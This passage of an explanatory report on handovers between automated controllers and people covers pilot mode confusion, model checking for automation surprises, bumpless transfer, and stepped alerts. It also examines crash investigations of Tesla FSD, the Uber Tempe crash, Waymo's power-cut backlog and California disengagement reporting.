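One question was how to abandon a takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle would push the levers forward again after the pilot had pulled them back, so the pilot had to disconnect it. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out this step. In a real takeoff, some might have noticed the levers moving, but they would have had little time to work out why.

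In another test, the simulator removed the signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway, and its indicators disappeared from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking at the display. A system that loses functions should therefore not rely on a disappearing symbol to show people which ones are gone.

Sarter and Woods also discuss an Airbus A320 that crashed near Bangalore in 1990. The aircraft had entered a mode that idled the engines and kept up its speed by descending. One of the three ways to enter this mode was to select a lower altitude when the aircraft was already close to its previous target, and the pilot may have done this without expecting the mode to change. The crew discovered the problem 10 seconds before impact, too late for the engines to recover from idle.

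### Searching for mismatches automatically

Engineers can look for some of these surprises before anyone flies the aircraft. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, describes both the machine and the operator's mental model as state machines, which list modes and the events that switch between them. A program runs the two together through every possible sequence of events and reports any after which the two no longer match.

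Rushby tested this on a surprise from a NASA simulator study of the MD-88 airliner. A captain climbing to 5,000 feet had armed a setting to level the aircraft off there. As the aircraft neared that altitude, the autopilot switched to a leveling-off mode and disarmed the setting. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb, which canceled the leveling-off mode. With nothing left to stop the climb, the aircraft reached about 5,500 feet. The only sign that the setting was no longer armed was a small display window that had gone blank.

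The program found this sequence in 0.24 seconds. Rushby then tried a repair that Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had proposed, and the program found that the repair created a new mismatch. Fixing that mismatch exposed another, and one more change removed them all.

The method can also test displays. Rushby modeled a pilot who sometimes misremembers whether the setting is armed, then added a light that showed its true state. If the pilot checked the light before every action, no action led to a surprise. The model did not include pilots who forget to check.

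This method can find flaws that simulator tests might miss, with little effort, but it depends on a good guess about what operators believe. Rushby also points out that it covers only a small part of human thinking, and he did not know whether the model matched the real autopilot. The results show that a surprise is possible but do not measure how often pilots will experience it.

### An example with three modes

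Suppose a car's driving system has three modes. In Full, it steers and controls speed. In Speed only, it controls speed and the driver steers. In Off, the driver does both. A single button switches the system from Off to Full, or from either Full or Speed only to Off. When the camera loses the lane markings, the system changes from Full to Speed only, and in the first design it changes back when the camera finds them again.

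The search starts with the system off and the driver aware of this. It tries every event, records each new pair of actual mode and believed mode, and repeats this from each new pair until no more appear. Three actual modes and three believed modes make at most nine pairs, and the driver is wrong about the mode in six of them. The table shows the shortest sequence of events that leads to a mismatch in each design, assuming that drivers turn the system on only where the markings are clear.

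| Design | Events | Actual mode | Driver believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes modes silently | Button, markings lost | Speed only | Full |
| Chimes when it stops steering, but resumes silently | Button, markings lost, markings return | Full | Speed only |
| Chimes, then waits for the driver to press the button before steering again | Button, markings lost, button | Off | Full |
| Has a separate button to resume steering, which works only when markings are visible | Button, markings lost, resume button | Speed only | Full |
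| As above, but the resume button lights up when it will work | None, if the driver hears the chime and checks the light | – | – |

The third design is the most dangerous because a driver who presses the button to take back the steering also turns off the speed control.

A system that turned off with a loud alarm when it lost the markings would have only two modes and two possible mismatches. With n modes there are n(n − 1) possible mismatches, so five modes allow 20. Engineers have to check them all, although good design can make many of them impossible.

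### When a gradual withdrawal is worth the confusion

A gradual withdrawal is worthwhile if the extra time prevents more failures than the extra modes cause. Suppose drivers fail in 10% of abrupt handovers. Keeping the speed control on for a few more seconds cuts this to 3% for drivers who understand what the car is doing, but those who misread the mode fail half the time. If x is the share of drivers who misread it:

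failure rate = (1 − x) × 3% + x × 50%

If 5% of drivers misread the mode during a gradual withdrawal, about 5.4% of handovers fail, which is fewer than with an abrupt stop. Gradual withdrawal becomes the worse option once about 15% of drivers misread the mode.

These figures are invented, but researchers could measure real ones in a simulator. They would have to test rare modes as well as common ones, because the pilots Sarter and Woods studied had the most trouble in unusual situations.

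### Bumpless transfer

When control passes between a person and a controller, the machine should not jump to a new setting. Engineers in process industries prevent such jumps with a method called bumpless transfer.

Suppose an automatic controller holds a steam valve 62% open, while the operator's manual dial is still set to 40%. Switching to manual control would suddenly close the valve by 22 percentage points. With bumpless transfer, the manual setting follows the automatic one, so the operator starts at 62%.

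The return to automatic control needs a similar adjustment. A common type of controller calculates:

valve opening = K × e + I

Here e is how many degrees too cold the liquid is, K is a constant and I is a correction that builds up while the liquid is too cold. Suppose K is 2, the liquid is 3 degrees too cold and the operator is holding the valve at 50%. If I has built up to 70, the valve will jump to 76% when the controller takes over. Resetting I to 44 just before the switch keeps the valve at 50%, because 2 × 3 + 44 = 50.

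The arithmetic prevents the valve from jumping, but it doesn't ensure that the valve's setting is right. On Flight 447, the automatic thrust control disconnected just after it had reduced power to slow the aircraft slightly, and the system then locked thrust at that level. The transfer was smooth, but it preserved a setting that suited only a brief maneuver. According to the BEA, the engines were running at 84% of their reference speed, while level flight needed 95%.

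Bumpless transfer can also hide a problem. On Flight 006, holding the wheel in place after the disconnection would have kept some of the autopilot's correction, but the aircraft was already rolling despite that correction. The airline's training manual called for pilots to adjust the rudder until the wheel was roughly centered before disconnecting the autopilot. That would have removed the need for the hidden correction, so the pilot would not have had to take it over.

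A smooth transfer therefore also needs a message. An operator who takes over a valve at 95% should be told that it is almost fully open and how long it has been that way.

### Stepped alerts and safe stops

Stepped alerts give people more time without changing what the controller does. In the tire example, the lane-keeping system used another 1% of its available correction each second. It could show a symbol at 40%, sound a chime at 60% and tell the driver to take the wheel at 80%, with 20 seconds between steps. The car would keep steering normally throughout, so the driver would not have to learn any new modes.

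The driving experiments support using sound and giving early signs of uncertainty, but they do not show how many steps are best. When roadworks leave only 5.5 seconds, there is probably time for only one.

More alarms can also make it harder to hear the important one. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the disconnection on Flight 447 and the long stall warning. BEA concluded that this noise affected the crew's response, and that they may not have recognized the stall warning. A stepped system therefore needs to silence less important alarms as the danger grows.

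If the person does not respond to the last alert, a machine that can stop safely should do so. The handover is then as clear as an abrupt disengagement, but the person has time to think because the machine is stationary. Where it stops matters, because a car that stops in a live traffic lane creates a new hazard.

An aircraft needs some other stable state, such as level flight. On Flight 447, a system that held a suitable nose angle and thrust for half a minute might have kept the aircraft stable while the left speed display was wrong. But it would have had to choose the thrust for level flight instead of keeping the last setting.

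### Controllers that degrade without changing modes

A learned controller's performance can degrade while its mode stays the same. A car's display may show that lane keeping is on while the network has fewer and fewer visible markings to steer by. The driver then knows the mode but misjudges how well the controller can perform in it. A search like Rushby's would find no mismatch, because neither state machine includes the loss of competence.

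People can sometimes see signs that a controller may be failing, such as the robots' slow or jerky movements in the FAIL-Detect tests. But an unusual action may also be a good one. The valve movements at the Japanese chemical plant were apparently good, yet they puzzled operators, which made them an automation surprise even though the mode had not changed.

Internal signals may also appear too late for the controller to withdraw gradually. Both the warning signs that Jeon and colleagues found in driving policies and ReAP's alarms in the robot tests came perhaps only a second or two before failure.

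Engineers can create modes by setting thresholds on a monitor's score. Suppose the car slows down whenever the score is above 0.80, and six successive scores are 0.78, 0.82, 0.79, 0.83, 0.76 and 0.81. The car would change modes five times. If it stayed slow until the score fell below 0.60, it would change only once. This technique, called hysteresis, makes the modes easier to follow, but the car will sometimes stay slow longer than it needs to.

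Because there are only a few modes, engineers can search them for mismatches, as in the three-mode example, but the search cannot show whether the score is right. If the network classifies an ambulance with high confidence as an ordinary car, the system may stay in its normal mode. Retraining can also change which situations produce a high score, so a driver's understanding of the "slow" mode may become outdated while its name and symbol stay the same.

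Shedding functions is also harder when one network produces several commands. If the network controls both steering and speed, a camera image that makes its steering unreliable may make its speed commands unreliable too. Slowing down avoids having to decide which function to trust, and it gives the driver more time. A separate, simpler system would have to slow the car, since the network's speed commands might be wrong.

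## Failures and handovers recorded in vehicles on public roads

Participants in takeover experiments nearly always get a clear warning, but investigators have found crashes on public roads in which the warning came too late or never came. Road vehicles have produced the largest public record of learned controllers handing over to people. That record is useful for learning how handovers fail, but it gives a poor estimate of how often they fail, because outsiders rarely know how far the cars drove or what their monitors detected.

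### Tesla's degradation monitor

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system, so the driver must always be ready to take over. In mid-2021, Tesla began removing radar from its cars and relying on cameras alone. It also added a failure monitor, the degradation detection system, which is supposed to detect poor camera visibility and alert the driver.

NHTSA began investigating FSD in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) described the alleged defect as a failure to react properly to such conditions. In March 2026, the agency replaced this preliminary evaluation, PE24031, with a deeper engineering analysis, EA26002. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the analysis, covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and defines the alleged defect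 as a failure to detect poor visibility and warn the driver, so the investigation is now mainly about the monitor.

By then the agency had identified nine crashes, including one that killed a person and another that injured someone. In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each of these, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. This looks like the shared-cause problem described earlier, because the controller and its monitor depend on the same cameras.

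Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on June 28, 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though an earlier alert would not necessarily have prevented them. NHTSA is also concerned about the updated monitor and is examining six more recent incidents.

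Nine crashes do not show how often the monitor fails, because successful handovers leave no crash to investigate. Suppose the monitor encountered dangerous glare 10,000 times, gave a timely alert in all but nine cases, and every miss led to a crash. NHTSA's file would contain nine crashes without a timely alert. It would also contain nine if the monitor encountered dangerous glare only 18 times and missed half of the cases.

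### What NHTSA asked Tesla to measure

In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asked for almost every part of a handover's time budget, for each kind of poor visibility that causes FSD to disengage.

| Interval requested | Part of the handover |
|---|---|
| From when the obstruction first comes into view to when the system recognizes it | Detection time |
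| From recognition to the decision to stay engaged or disengage | Part of the alert time, if the system decides before it alerts the driver |
| From first detection to any alert | Alert time |
| From alert to disengagement | Time in which the car still drives while the person prepares to take over |

NHTSA also asked for the interval between the last visibility alert and each crash. This is longer than the lead time, because a driver who starts braking at the moment of impact is too late. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle at constant speed:

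lead time = time from alert to impact − v / (2a)

Here v is the car's speed and a is how hard it can brake. If the car is traveling at 30 meters per second and can brake at 6 meters per second squared, the second term is 2.5 seconds, so an alert four seconds before impact leaves 1.5 seconds of lead time. A driver who started braking 2.25 seconds after the alert, the average in experiments with urgent handovers, would hit the obstacle, but at about 16 meters per second instead of 30.

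NHTSA also asked which visibility conditions the system cannot recognize. Tesla can list only those in which its tests or crash reviews have exposed a failure, which is the basic difficulty with an implicit envelope. The monitor also seems to have an implicit envelope, since NHTSA asked for the size of its training datasets and how many examples showed fog, glare or dust.

The agency also asked whether Tesla's public statements match what FSD can do. Tesla's website says that the driver must actively supervise. But Tesla has posted that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and its chief executive, Elon Musk, has written that it "can operate in all conditions". Such statements could make drivers less ready to take over in fog, even though Tesla requires supervision. NHTSA said the nine drivers may not have known that FSD had reached its limits, or that they were responsible for intervening.

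### Tesla's response

The answers about timing were due on August 12, 2026. According to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), Tesla received an extension to September 23 for eight other answers because it needed more time to find and compile the material. These include the details of each crash, the design of the alerts and the changes meant to reduce false detections.

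The answers may stay confidential. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold the marked parts of an earlier submission. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that a later response has no public version.

Tesla's public position therefore has to be pieced together. The company said on an April 2025 earnings call that direct photon counting eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. NHTSA has asked for the test results and a list of the cars that have it. Even if the technique works as described, it would presumably help less with dust or fog, which block the camera's view. Tesla also told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labeling had prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, which the agency believes may have led to underreporting.

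Transport Topics' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026) reports that Tesla did not immediately comment when the agency upgraded the inquiry. The upgrade could lead NHTSA to seek a recall, but it is not a finding that the cars are defective.

### Quieter alerts and fewer false alarms

In 2024, an update changed the color of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla why. Drivers in the takeover experiments responded faster to requests with sound, and a driver who is looking away may not notice a silent alert.

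Tesla may have had a reasonable motive for not sounding a chime with every degradation alert. If most alerts came when FSD was still driving well, drivers would have learned to ignore the chime. Stepped alerts, with a sound only when the monitor's score gets worse, might be a compromise.

NHTSA has also asked what Tesla did to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the unnecessary braking they cause, and whether these changes made the monitor miss more real cases. It requested the alarm threshold and counts of correct alarms, false alarms, misses and cases where the monitor correctly gave no alarm. If the test conditions resemble ordinary driving, these four counts would be a better basis for judging the monitor than the nine crashes are.

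Regulators can press a manufacturer about both unnecessary braking and missed warnings. In 2022, NHTSA began investigating unexpected braking in Tesla cars using driver assistance. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency closed the inquiry on July 2, 2026, the date of its letter about missed warnings, citing a low demonstrated hazard. This is some evidence that unnecessary slowing causes little direct harm.

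### Hazards that drivers could have seen

NHTSA investigated Tesla's older Autopilot system in an earlier inquiry, EA22002. By the time it opened the inquiry in June 2022, the agency had analyzed 16 crashes into emergency vehicles, road maintenance vehicles and similar scenes. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before the first impact, which was too late for any driver to be expected to take over safely.

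A simple explanation for these late disengagements is that the car detected the danger only just before the crash. Some people suspect that the system switches off to avoid blame, but a late disengagement doesn't keep a crash out of NHTSA's data, because the reporting order covers any crash in which the system was on within the preceding 30 seconds.

For 109 crashes, NHTSA estimated how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver.

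| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In 59 of the 109 crashes, an attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to respond to the hazard. These drivers needed to watch the road because they could not rely on the car to warn them. A monitor could have warned many of them in time if it had recognized the hazard when it first became visible, but it would have been almost useless if it had recognized the hazard only when Autopilot disengaged.

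When NHTSA closed the inquiry, it attributed the pattern partly to Autopilot's design. The system was easy to turn on and did much of the driving, which encouraged drivers to be confident in it, but its checks on whether they were paying attention were weak. In December 2023, Tesla filed a recall covering every model equipped with any version of Autopilot.

Other makers' systems have the same weakness. In Philadelphia, a Ford driver using partial automation hit stopped vehicles while traveling at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. The NTSB attributed the driver's failure to respond to a combination of substance use, speeding, and disengagement from driving, which probably involved a cell phone and overreliance on the automation. The car's collision avoidance system would have been more likely to help at the speed limit. A car needs about 2.6 times the braking distance at 72 mph that it needs at 45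 mph, so the same detection range leaves the driver much less time to react.

In some reported failures, the car creates the hazard. In a separate inquiry, PE25012, NHTSA is examining reports that FSD moved into oncoming lanes with little notice. An attentive driver can see a stopped truck ahead but may have no sign that the car is about to change lanes, so the agency is also reviewing what warning the car gives of its next move.

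### The Uber test car in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was running an experimental automated driving system with a safety driver on board. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the victim as a 49-year-old who was crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

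The Uber test car's sensors first detected the pedestrian about six seconds before impact, when the car was traveling at 43 mph. The software classified her as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle, and its prediction of her path also changed. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". People often cross city streets mid-block, so Uber was testing the car in conditions its software was not designed for.

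In a fatal crash, Uber's self-driving system recognized the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, a feature called action suppression then blocked braking for one second while the system alerted the safety driver and handed back control. Uber's engineers had added this delay to prevent violent maneuvers in response to false alarms. The safety driver, who according to police had been watching a television show, began braking only after the impact.

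By a rough calculation, braking immediately would have slowed the car to about 22 mph before impact, assuming it was still traveling at 43 mph and could brake at 6 meters per second squared. Braking after the one-second delay would have slowed it only to about 40 mph. The car could no longer have stopped in time either way, but a pedestrian is much more likely to survive an impact at the lower speed.

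Uber had therefore reduced false alarms with a delay that used up nearly all the time left to respond to a real danger. Delaying a maneuver to confirm a danger can make sense when the danger is ten seconds away. With 1.2 seconds left, the car should have braked and alerted the driver at the same time, since the average driver in an urgent takeover experiment takes longer than that to respond.

### Cars that stopped in live lanes

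Stopping is often a good fallback, but it can be dangerous on a freeway. Two Tesla drivers died in October 2025 after their cars stopped in live lanes and other vehicles hit them. In both cases, Tesla reported to NHTSA that it had verified that driver assistance was engaged.

Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes both crashes. On October 6, a Model 3 stopped in the center lane of Interstate 4 in Florida at about 9:25 p.m. A truck clipped it and pushed it into another truck. On October 31, another Model 3 stopped on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, just after 3 a.m., and a pickup truck hit it from behind. Lambert (2026), in *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*, reported on the Mesa crash after matching it to one of Tesla's filings.

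The public reports give no cause for the stops. The drivers may have stopped responding to alerts, and the cars halted as a fallback. The cars may also have braked for something that wasn't there, or stopped because of another fault. The remedy depends on the cause. If the drivers were unresponsive, engineers could train the cars to reach the shoulder before stopping. If the cars braked for nothing, the perception system needs fixing, and the driver needs a quick way to get the car moving again.

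Tesla redacted the narrative, the software version and the field for the operating area in both reports, so outsiders cannot choose between these explanations.

### A driver who overrode the system

A crash can also look like an automation failure when the person was controlling the car's speed. A Tesla Model 3 hit a family's home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode the driver assistance. NHTSA is also investigating, according to Campbell (2026), *NTSB Investigators Confirm Tesla Driver Overrode Full Self-Driving System In Fatal Crash*.

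A driver who presses the accelerator starts a handover, whether or not they mean to. The pedal's position alone is not enough to establish what the driver believed. They might have mistaken the accelerator for the brake, or expected the car to keep protecting against a collision. The second error would be mode confusion, which engineers could reduce with a clearer display or by limiting acceleration toward an obstacle.

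The case also shows that crash counts can mislead. A system that was on shortly before a crash did not necessarily cause it, and investigators need recordings of the pedals and steering wheel to find out. A driver's last-second steering also does not show that the automation had performed well until then.

### When many cars ask for help at once

Each Tesla has its own driver as a fallback, while a driverless fleet shares a smaller number of remote workers. Sharing works well as long as the cars need help at different times. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, confirmation requests from Waymo's cars created a backlog. Waymo explained that these requests began as a precaution during its early deployment. They made sense for a small fleet, but the fleet had since grown large enough for them to cause congestion.

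Suppose each car in a fleet asks for help once every 100 minutes on average, and each request occupies a worker for two minutes. With 1,000 cars, an average of 20 workers are busy. If the requests are independent, the number of busy workers follows a Poisson distribution with a standard deviation of about 4.5, the square root of the mean. With 35 workers, at least one car would be waiting for a free worker less than 0.1% of the time.

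With 10,000 cars, an average of 200 workers are busy, with a standard deviation of about 14. A team of 250 is enough for the same standard of service. Ten times as many cars need only about seven times as many workers, because independent fluctuations partly cancel out.

During a power cut, the cars' requests for help are no longer independent. If it causes a third of the cars to request help at the same moment, the two fleets compare as follows.

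| | 1,000 cars | 10,000 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of busy workers | 20 | 200 |
| Workers on duty | 35 | 250 |
| Requests at the start of the power cut | 333 | 3,333 |
| Time to answer them all, with no other requests | 19 min | 27 min |

The large fleet recovers more slowly because its staffing is more efficient on an ordinary day. The real delay would be longer because other cars would still need help and the same car might need it again at the next junction. The large fleet would need 3,333 workers to answer every car immediately, and on average about 94% of them would be idle.

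Companies therefore need to reduce sudden peaks in requests for help as well as hire enough staff to handle them. They can design cars to wait safely out of the way, have staff answer one question for all the cars at the same junction, or stop sending more cars into the affected area. A company can test these measures by simulating a city-wide failure. Its average response time on a normal day is almost no help in predicting how the team would cope with one.

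The same event can also affect cars that each have a driver. A dust storm might make hundreds of FSD monitors raise an alarm, or fail to, within a few minutes. No queue would form, but several drivers on the same stretch of road might brake or swerve at once. A takeover that would be safe in steadily moving traffic could then cause a collision.

### California's disengagement reports

Companies with a permit to test autonomous vehicles in California have had to report their test mileage and disengagements to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) each year. The rules define a disengagement as switching off the autonomous mode because the technology failed or because safe operation required the test driver to take immediate control.

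These reports include mileage, which most crash records lack. For several reasons, however, the number of reported events per mile is not a failure rate and is a poor basis for ranking the companies.

The definition requires a judgment about what would have happened without the takeover. Suppose a test driver takes over 100 times in 100,000 miles, and the car would have crashed in nine of those cases. A company that counts every takeover would report one disengagement per 1,000 miles. With the same car and driver, a company that replays each case in a simulator and counts only the nine would report one per 11,111 miles. Both might believe they are following the rules. Zhou and colleagues' retraining method discards casual takeovers, which requires a similar judgment.

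A silent failure that the driver does not notice may never be counted. If an inattentive driver takes control half as often as a careful one, the company's figures improve while its tests become more dangerous. Publishing rankings based on these figures could encourage companies to tell their drivers to wait longer before intervening.

The disengagement rate also depends on how difficult the driving is. One company may test in dense city traffic and another on empty suburban roads. A company may also move its cars to harder streets as the controller improves, which can keep the rate steady. An annual total also combines disengagements from a retrained controller with those from the version that drove most of the year's miles, and the two may behave differently.

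The reports also omit much of the driving that matters to the public. They cover only testing, which excludes commercial service under a deployment permit. They also exclude Level 2 systems such as FSD, which California does not treat as autonomous. A driverless car has nobody in the driver's seat to take over, and it can request remote advice without leaving autonomous mode, so thousands of requests during a power cut could add nothing to the disengagement count.

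In April 2025, the DMV proposed shifting its reporting requirements toward system failures, hard braking and vehicles that become immobilized. Counts of immobilized vehicles would be much better evidence about events like the San Francisco power cut, but they would still need to be compared with miles driven in similar conditions.

Disengagement reports can still help when a company uses them internally. Its engineers know the routes, the software versions and the instructions given to drivers, and they can replay each takeover. A sudden rise in disengagements after an update, on the same roads with the same drivers, is a good reason to investigate.

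### What outsiders cannot find out

Companies have some legitimate reasons for secrecy. In a lawsuit over The Washington Post's request for records, Tesla argued that releasing its crash data would help its competitors (The Drive, *Elon Musk's Tesla Cries 'Competitive Harm' Over Self-Driving Crash Data Disclosure*). A federal judge partly agreed, ruling that crash narratives and data on hardware and software versions qualify as confidential (Mealey's, *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records*, 2026). But the judge did not find that NHTSA had shown that disclosing data on the operational design domain would cause harm.

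NHTSA can see much of the information it withholds from the public, so redaction limits outside researchers more than the regulator. Other gaps affect everyone, because nobody has recorded the information or combined it in a usable form.

| Redacted or missing | What it prevents people from concluding |
|---|---|
| Software version | Whether the car had the updated monitor |
| Crash narrative | Whether an alert sounded and how the driver responded |
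| Operational design domain field | Whether the car was inside its declared envelope |
| Miles driven in each kind of visibility | How often the system fails in fog or glare |
| Failures that drivers corrected in time | How often the monitor gives a usable warning |
| Comparable crashes without automation | Whether the system is safer than an ordinary driver in the same conditions |

In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly miles in each driving mode. NHTSA could use those figures to calculate an overall crash rate, but to calculate a rate for poor visibility it would also need the share of miles driven in fog, dust or glare. Suppose FSD had nine poor-visibility crashes in a billion total miles. If 1% of those miles were in poor visibility, the rate in those conditions would be 0.9 crashes per million miles. If the share were 10%, the rate would be 0.09.

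Comparisons between manufacturers are also unreliable. National Law Review explains that some cars send crash data to their makers automatically while others do not, which skews the federal figures. A company that relies on customers to report crashes may learn about fewer of them, or may not learn that the automation was on. Its cars would then look safer than those of a company that detects every serious impact.

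Reports can also arrive too late to reveal a new problem. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) opened an inquiry into crash reports that Tesla had submitted several months or more after the crashes. By then, an update may have replaced the versions of the controller and its monitor that were running at the time of the crash.
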